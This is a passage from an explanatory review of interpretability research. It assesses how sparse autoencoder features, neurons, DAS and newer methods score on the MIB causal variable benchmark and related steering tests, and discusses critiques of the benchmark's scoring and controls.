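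Any weakness in MIB's SAE baseline carries over to later work that copies the benchmark's scores, such as *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which compares them with a new method.

Chang and colleagues did rerun part of the test. They generated 10,000 multiple-choice questions in MIB's format and tested Gemma-2 2B above the last token only, using 200 pairs for training and 200 test pairs for each variable. The output should change on every test pair, so a swap that does nothing earns no credit. They also tightened the scoring. MIB accepts any continuation in which the expected letter appears after a space, which they considered too lenient, so they required the model's top-ranked token to be the letter itself. These are their average scores over five runs, in percent:

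| Method | Position | Letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 |
| Principal components with a mask | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| SAE features with a mask | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Neurons with a mask | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 |

SAE features score slightly higher than neurons on average, entirely because of their higher score on the letter. The neurons' letter score of 66.1 is surprisingly low, since Chang and colleagues found that copying the full vector at layer 24 transfers the letter on at least 96% of pairs. A limit on mask size may explain this. Chang and colleagues capped their own method at 1,152 dimensions, half the vector. In the one run for which they list sizes, the neuron mask for position swapped 1,152 neurons and the one for the letter swapped 1,142. The corresponding SAE masks swapped 109 and 166 features.

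If a cap was the cause, the neurons' high scores for the letter in MIB depended on being able to swap almost everything, and SAE features are the better choice when a swap has to be small. For the position, SAE features are still 7.5 points behind neurons, although scores for both varied by 5 or 6 points from run to run. The position of the right option gives the firmest support of any MIB variable for the finding against SAEs, because the gap is large in both models and on both sets of questions, copying everything is not a good solution, and the stricter test also favours neurons.

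### What DAS's lead means

Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS led, since its training is supervised. They call it a skyline, a mark against which to measure methods that learn features without labels. Chang and colleagues also found DAS far ahead on the position, but trying it at all 26 layers and ten subspace sizes took about 510 minutes per run, compared with about 15 minutes for each kind of mask.

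Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, question whether a larger effect from DAS means that it has located a variable better. They start from a puzzle in published results, where swapping a learned part of a hidden vector often changes the output more than swapping the whole vector does. Write Δ for the difference between the counterfactual and base vectors, and w for the gradient of the output, meaning the direction in which the output rises fastest. To first order (that is, treating the output as a linear function of the vector), copying the full vector changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length one changes it by

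(w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects add up to w·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions, so one effect can exceed the total only if the others combined move the output in the opposite direction.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the full vector changes the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and copying only the part along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full vector because copying along it moves the vector 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ, and not because it represents the variable more cleanly.

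Cross-entropy, the loss MIB uses for DAS, keeps falling as the target output becomes more probable, so it favours directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last hidden vector before the output, copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than that in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times the full effect, depending on the model. When they trained DAS from the same starting points to match the full effect instead of maximising the target's probability, its effect was typically within 3% of the full effect. Inside six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, and training it to match the whole-vector effect removed most of the excess.

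They did not rerun MIB, but they discuss what its scores can show. When the full-vector swap gets every pair right, accuracy cannot show whether swapping a learned part of the vector has a larger effect. When the full-vector swap fails on some pairs, the learned part can score higher by changing the output more strongly. In their experiments inside the smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than the full-vector swap at 16,489 locations, and was significantly more accurate at 8,800 of them. Two methods with the same accuracy can also differ in how much of their effect the model itself produces.

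This argument applies less directly to MIB than to the tasks Tanyel and Ayvaz used. In their tasks the desired output is always the counterfactual's own answer, so there is no obvious reason for the rest of the vector to interfere with it. In MIB there often is a reason, as when a swap should change a city's country but not its continent, and the rest of the vector holds information that should not be transferred. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that the full-vector swap should fail on RAVEL for this reason. DAS's lead over the full vector on RAVEL, or on the position of the right option, is therefore not in itself a sign of a problem.

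The letter is closer to their case, because the desired output is the counterfactual's own answer on every pair. On the synthetic questions in Gemma-2, DAS averages 95 across layers for the letter, and the full vector averages 61. Mueller and colleagues attribute the gap to the option's position, which the full vector also carries and which interferes when everything is copied. They say DAS can separate the letter from the position at almost every layer. That is plausible, but training could also have found directions that force out the right letter at layers where the model makes little use of it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so DAS's high average is weaker evidence than it seems about where the model keeps the letter.

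The consequences for SAE features and neurons are less clear. Their masks use the same cross-entropy loss, and the proof covers any set of directions at right angles, which includes neurons. A neuron mask could in principle score higher by leaving out neurons that push the output back toward its original value. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their decomposition does not extend to sparse dictionaries, and of the methods trained for a larger effect, they measured only DAS. Their results therefore don't show whether the loss inflates scores more for neurons than for SAE features.

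## How the dispute over sparse autoencoders took up the result, 2025 to 2026

What MIB's result means for SAEs depends on what they are used for. Researchers who already know which concept to look for can use supervised methods, and by mid-2025 two benchmarks, MIB and AxBench, had found that these do better than SAEs. Wu and colleagues released AxBench in early 2025 to test steering, in which a researcher alters a model's hidden vectors as it generates text so that the text takes up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompting the model to mention the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than turning up an SAE feature. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose first author, Aaron Mueller, is also the first author of MIB, cites both benchmarks in advising researchers to use supervised methods whenever they know the concepts in advance.

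### Concepts nobody has named yet

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to defend SAEs in *Position*. SAEs have done badly at probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, where the researcher supplies the concept. In other tasks the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. An SAE provides a list of candidates, whereas a probe or DAS needs the concept to be specified in advance. Peng and colleagues also argue that SAEs can be expected to do worse when the concept is known, because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original hidden vector.

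This argument applies to MIB, which supplies all its variables in advance. It explains reasonably well why DAS, which uses those variables to learn its directions, beats SAE features. It explains less well why neurons also beat them, since neurons are not learned from the variables either. Unless poorly trained masks are to blame, the low scores for the position of the right option suggest that no set of SAE features cleanly represents that position. In that case, someone reading through the features would not have discovered the variable either.

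How much this matters depends on what the researcher hopes to discover. In the headline example, a feature only has to track something in the text, whether or not the language model uses it, so MIB has no bearing on the result. The poem example is about the model's own computation, so a dictionary that lacks the variables the model uses gives an incomplete account. An incomplete dictionary may still be useful, since individual neurons are so hard to interpret.

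SAE features are not always easy to interpret in context, though. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues decomposed hidden vectors into their active SAE features and had a language model judge whether each feature's published description fitted the text. On average, the descriptions of about 75% of the active features did not fit. Weighted by their size in the reconstruction, the features whose descriptions did fit accounted for only 29% of the total. Some of the fault may lie with the descriptions, which a language model had written from examples of text that activated each feature.

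### Steering with better-chosen features

Poor descriptions could also have lowered the SAE scores on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features for Gemma-2 9B differently, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

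With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but prompting still did better. Random features with their original descriptions scored about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the improvement did not come from an easier setup alone.

AxBench drew its concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that matched one of their tags well. A dictionary could easily contain 50 features that steer well and still lack suitable features for most of the concepts a user might ask for. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is therefore good evidence that AxBench underrated the best SAE features, but weaker evidence that SAEs can steer towards whichever concept a user chooses.

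Little of this helps SAEs on MIB, because MIB does not use written descriptions and already selects SAE features with supervision, as Jørgensen and Hansen wanted. Their point about tuning does apply to MIB, because its masks received so little training on the synthetic questions.

### One concept, many features

It is still unclear why SAE features, which look much cleaner than neurons, can do worse when researchers swap them. Experiments by Mueller, Lee and colleagues suggest part of an answer. The team generated about 380,000 sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then examined SAE features for two models, Gemma-2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

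SAE features were clearly better than neurons for reading the four concepts. Most features were informative about only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about 10 of them before its accuracy levelled off.

The researchers got a different result when they intervened on the features. For each concept value, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much every concept had changed. With standard SAEs on Gemma-2, the intended change averaged only 0.25 to 0.29 times the sum of the unintended changes to seven to nine other values. The average side effect was therefore smaller than the intended change, but the feature did not control its concept cleanly. Top-k SAEs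 did better, at 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers changed two features at once, the effects were almost exactly additive, so interactions between features did not cause the side effects.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had reported earlier in 2025 that the features that detect a concept in a model's input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A feature whose activating examples clearly share a concept can therefore still be a poor way to change the model's behaviour. This makes the early enthusiasm for SAEs easier to reconcile with their results on MIB.

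It does not fully account for those results. A mask can select any number of features, so spreading a concept over ten features does not lower the MIB score unless training finds only some of them. Setting one feature to five times its maximum is also much cruder than copying a set of values from a real input, and some of the side effects may come from pushing the model so far outside its normal range.

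### Random features as a control

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, about whether SAEs learn the model's features at all. They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs they tried reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

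Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with ones whose training they had restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They tested both on Gemma-2 2B by swapping city facts from RAVEL with a trained mask, much as in MIB.

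Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most sparsity levels. The milder version matched them and reached 0.78 at its best, which is the basis for the claim that random baselines do as well as trained SAEs. But calling these directions random is generous. A direction with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r, and training is free to choose it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction leaves plenty of room for learning.

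The version with fully random directions is a better control, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62. A swap that does nothing scores about 0.5, as on MIB's version of RAVEL, so random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAEs' gain over doing nothing. That share is surprisingly large, but learning the directions still made a real difference on this causal test. The gap was much smaller on probing with a single feature, and at one sparsity level the trained and random versions both scored 0.70.

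Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their critique mainly weakens favourable results, because a good score means less if random directions come close to it. MIB's result was already unfavourable, but the control would still be useful there. Training a mask over a random dictionary would show how much of the SAE features' score on multiple choice comes from having thousands of directions to choose from.

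### Non-linear variants of DAS

Other researchers have since entered new methods on MIB's causal variable track or run them on its tasks. In the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, a single team entered this track, with two variants of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small neural network. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1, again giving the mean across layers followed by the best layer in brackets:

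| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with tanh and a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Position, synthetic questions | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |

The gains on RAVEL are large, especially for the country attribute, which ordinary DAS had barely separated from a city's other attributes. Results for the carry variable did not improve.

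Higher scores from non-linear methods are harder to interpret. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can make almost any algorithm appear to match a model. For example, suppose a model has memorised the answer to every sum and never computes a carry. A flexible featurizer could still compute the carry from the two numbers in the hidden vector and output it as a separate feature. When a researcher changes that feature from 1 to 0 for 17 + 25, the featurizer's inverse could return the hidden vector for 10 + 22. The model would then answer 32, as the algorithm predicts, and the swap would pass even though only the featurizer had computed the carry.

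Linear methods like DAS have much less room to invent a variable, because they can only rotate the vector and replace some of its coordinates. It is unclear how far the warning applies to the competition entries. Arad and colleagues describe the added network as active only during training, which would leave a simpler swap at test time, but they still ask for further checks that the features reflect variables the model uses. The flat score for the carry is mildly reassuring, since a method that could invent any variable should have invented that one too. However, the team entered only the simpler variant for the carry.

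### An unsupervised method that does better

SAEs might also have lost because MIB is too hard for any features learned without labels. *From Directions to Regions* gives some evidence against this. Shafran and colleagues used a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical method that divides the space of hidden vectors into regions. It describes a vector h by the region it falls in and its place within that region:

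h ≈ μ + Wz

Here μ is the centre of the region, the columns of W are a few directions along which vectors in that region vary, and z gives the position along them. An SAE uses the same dictionary of directions everywhere, whereas this method has a separate set for each region. The researchers trained a mask to choose among the centres and local directions, just as MIB does for SAE features. These are the scores at the best layer:

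| Model | Variable | SAE features | Neurons | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Position | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
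| | Position | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Regions score higher than SAE features in all eight rows and higher than neurons in five, and for the continent they score slightly higher than DAS. So unsupervised features do not always fail this test. But for the position of the correct option, regions, like SAE features, score lower than neurons in both models. Shafran and colleagues found that the centres alone were enough for the city facts in Gemma-2, but that the score for position fell from 80 to 39 without the local directions, only a little above the 33 scored by a swap that changes nothing.

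The comparison is not quite even. Shafran and colleagues scored their own method on MIB's validation data but copied the other scores from the MIB paper. They also say they trained the method on MIB's training data. If they used that data to train the regions as well as the mask, their method had an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. The SAEs of Makelov and colleagues had benefited from the same kind of advantage.

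### Random subspaces, more training and new labels

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) changed the source of the training targets. DAS needs an algorithm that gives the right output for every swap. In the new method, the researcher only lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce, and the target comes from the model's own probabilities. For multiple choice, the researcher lists the four option letters and specifies that the base should take on the counterfactual's position. The method then learns a linear subspace, as DAS does. It does not need correct answers for its targets, but someone must still name the variable, so it cannot replace an SAE for discovering variables. For the carry, the researcher must know how to add even to list the two possible answers.

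At the best layer, Muratore and Mathis's method matched or beat the published DAS scores on multiple choice and addition in all but two cases, where it trailed by about a point. On RAVEL it trailed DAS throughout. They attributed the gains to using more data and more training steps than MIB gave its baselines. When they gave DAS the same, the two methods performed equally well, so MIB's published scores understate what DAS can do. Muratore and Mathis did not retrain the masks, so their work does not show whether extra training would help SAE features more than neurons.

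Muratore and Mathis also added a control that MIB lacked, random subspaces with as many dimensions as DAS used. These scored 33 on the position of the correct option in every model, and 26 on the carry. SAE features average 51 to 58 on position, so they capture part of that variable. Most of the scores come from single runs. At the one location where Muratore and Mathis trained their method three times, the results varied by about 0.9 points, far less than the gap between SAE features and neurons there. Chang and colleagues had found much larger variation with masks.

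The scoring may explain part of the difficulty with the carry in Gemma-2. At one layer, the method got 46% of pairs right by MIB's rule, which requires the model to write out the expected number. When Muratore and Mathis only checked which of the two possible sums the model ranked higher, the figure was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The swap often moved the model toward the expected sum, but the model then wrote a number that was neither sum. They also noticed that addition scores differ between versions of the MIB paper, and used those from the latest version, which they could reproduce with the published code.

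The position of the right option looks much more like a variable the model really has. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with the usual capital-letter labels in Gemma-2 2B, then changed the labels without retraining. With lower-case letters, every swap worked. Swaps moved the answer to the right position 92 to 96% of the time when only the counterfactual had digit labels, but only 45 to 49% of the time when the base had them. The model answers questions with digit labels correctly 95% of the time, so it must partly rely on something else to answer them. DAS behaved in the same way. A linear subspace that carries over to labels not used in training is unlikely to be an accident of fitting, so it is hard to explain the SAE features' low scores for position by saying that the model has no such variable.
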